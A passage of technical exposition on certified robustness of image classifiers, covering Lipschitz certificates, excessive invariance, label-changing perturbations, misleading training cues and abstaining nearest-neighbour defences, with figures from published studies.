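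For the ship with scores of 3.2 and 1.1 and L = 1, the extra class scores 2.51 at ε = 1, so the network outputs "ship". At ε = 1.5, the extra class scores 3.22 and the network correctly abstains, because ε exceeds the certified radius of 1.48.

A designer who doesn't know how large the next disturbance will be still has to choose a target radius, and a larger radius can reduce accuracy. Training LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its clean accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points.

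A wrong target makes the network less useful but doesn't invalidate the bound. At any distance r, the margin is at least M − √2 · L · r, whatever ε the designer chose. If a disturbance is 10% longer than the ship's certified radius, the margin can fall to −0.21 but no lower. Training against attacks provides no such bound, and robustness can end abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues note that a network trained with PGD on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

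A gradual change in the scores doesn't ensure a gradual fall in accuracy. If training left every image with a certified radius of 0.15, certified accuracy would drop from 100% to zero between radii of 0.14 and 0.16. Published networks lose accuracy more gradually. For example, the certified accuracy of the best LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 falls by about 13 points each time the radius grows by 36/255.

Certificates can also help an attacker. Someone who can see an image's certified radius knows that no smaller perturbation will work and can start searching beyond that radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to it.

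### When a small change alters the correct answer

A certificate is useful only if the correct label stays the same within its radius. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes this as a "subtle" assumption of the usual formulation, and makes the same assumption for programs that imitate natural changes such as weather, so both strategies depend on it. A Lipschitz limit sets a maximum rate of change for the scores but no minimum, so a network can satisfy it and still fail to respond to input changes that alter the correct label.

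Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much ordinary networks ignore. They built an image classifier from reversible steps, so that it turns the numbers in an image into an equally long list and can also run backwards. The classifier uses the first part of the list as its class scores and ignores the rest. The experiment then had three steps:

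1. Run two images of different classes through the network.
2. Combine the class scores of the first image with the ignored numbers of the second.
3. Run the network backwards on the combined list.

The result looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, where the reversible network was about as accurate as standard ones. A gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which trains the network to produce scores that predict the label, but not to use everything in the image that bears on the class.

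These changes can be any size. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether excessive invariance also occurs within the small changes that robust networks are meant to handle. For each handwritten digit, their program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the image towards it within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

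The table shows how often networks agreed with people on the program's images that had changed class, in per cent:

| Network | Unedited digits | Edits up to 0.3 | Edits up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99 | 33 | 51 |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 99 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 99 | 0 | 8 |

Both robust networks did much worse than the ordinary one, keeping their original answers when people changed theirs. The samples are small, though, with only about 20 images in the middle column.

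A certificate didn't prevent this. One network had a proven accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images with changes of that size, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the accuracy it covered was based on labels that no longer fitted the images. The network didn't rely on a Lipschitz limit, but a Lipschitz certificate for changes of the same size would have the same fault.

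In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, an ℓ2 change of up to 4.5. Current Lipschitz certificates cover much smaller changes. The GloRo demonstration on the same digits used a radius of 1.58. Probably few clear digits change class within that distance, though an ambiguous digit can. The problem would therefore get worse as certified radii grow. It can also extend beyond the training radius, since networks trained with PGD at 0.2 were more vulnerable than an ordinary network to label-changing edits of 0.3 or more.

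Small changes can also alter what people see in photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained against attacks to find small perturbations, mainly in the ℓ2 norm, that strongly changed the category people reported. Perturbations found with ordinary networks did not have this effect. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues found that many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images their network misclassified no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

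Robust training can also make a network's invariances more like a person's. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that differ greatly from an original but produce the same response in a network. People recognised the images from attack-trained networks significantly more often than those from ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because a robust network may ignore fewer of the things people notice far from the original image, yet still keep the same answer close to it when the answer should change.

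### Misleading cues and changed labels

A stability constraint can make a network favour the wrong evidence. Tramèr and colleagues give an artificial example in which the correct label is the sign of one feature, whose value is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is always +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label. When people assemble a training set, they leave out unusual cases, so the two features agree more often. With suitable settings, the second feature matches the label 99% of the time in the training set but only 50.5% in use.

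A classifier that relies on the first feature is always right, but a change of 0.5 can flip its answer. One that relies on the second feature tolerates any change below 1. If the designer requires a radius of 0.9, only the second classifier qualifies. It scores 99% in testing, but its accuracy falls to about 50% in use, even though all its certificates remain valid. Handwritten digits contain a similar cue, because the number of bright pixels helps predict the digit 8 and small changes to the image hardly affect that number.

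One remedy is to vary the misleading feature at random during training so that the network can't rely on it, but the designer must first know which feature is misleading. For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attack and also applied small rotations and shifts to the training images. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited images, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

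No limit on sensitivity can protect a network against a change in the labelling rule. Suppose a port authority decides that barges now count as ships, and 10% of the pictures show barges. A network that correctly rejected all the barges before the decision now gets them all wrong. The pictures haven't changed, so δ is zero and the network's outputs stay the same, with or without the Lipschitz inequality. Only new labels or instructions can correct the error.

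### Is a Lipschitz limit necessary?

A designer might also get some protection without limiting the network's sensitivity. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a network in which a tiny change to the input can move the internal features any distance, but the adversary can move them only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace.

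If the classifier must always give an answer, this adversary still wins often. However well the features separate the classes, there is at least one class for which it succeeds about half the time or more on nearly every example. The proof is geometric:

1. Draw a ball in feature space so large that nearly all real examples lie close to its centre, relative to its radius.
2. The classifier assigns every point in the ball to some class, so at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume.
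3. Start from an example of that class and pick a random point in the ball. The chance that it belongs to another class is about one half or more, and the direction towards it is random. Moving far enough in a random direction therefore changes the answer about half the time or more.

Allowing the classifier to abstain changes the result. Balcan and colleagues' classifier finds the nearest training example in feature space and copies its label, but only if that example is within a distance τ. Otherwise it answers "don't know". To cause an error, the adversary must now bring the features within τ of a training example from the wrong class. If it moves along a random line, its chance of success is at most

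m · (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹,

where m is the number of training examples, n is the number of features, and r is the distance from the original features to the nearest training example of another class. In many dimensions, a random line almost never passes close to a given point. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, the bound is about two in ten million when τ is 95% of r. At 98%, however, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so the classes must lie well apart in feature space.

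They tested this on CIFAR-10 with features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and others far apart. A linear classifier on these features misclassified 5.6% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones. With τ = 2, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassified 33.4% of attacked images and almost never abstained on clean ones. Deleting training examples within a distance of 2 of another class reduced the error on attacked images to 4.8%. The classifier then misclassified 4.1% of clean images and abstained on 3.3% of them.

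These figures come from a test that moved the features directly along random lines. A real attacker would look for pixel changes that move the features towards the wrong class, so the figures don't describe real attacks on pixels. Balcan and colleagues present their model as an abstraction and accept that no defence works if the adversary can move the features anywhere. Their error rate also doesn't count abstentions on attacked images, even though an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could succeed by making it abstain.

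A Lipschitz network that abstains when its certified radius is small rejects images near a boundary between classes. The nearest-neighbour rule rejects images whose features are far from the training data, which could include a foggy picture that a constrained network would misclassify with a large margin. But the rule still needs a distance in feature space and a threshold τ, and nothing guarantees that fog will move a picture's features beyond τ. If the features do move that far, the system gives no answer, which helps only if a person or another sensor can take over.
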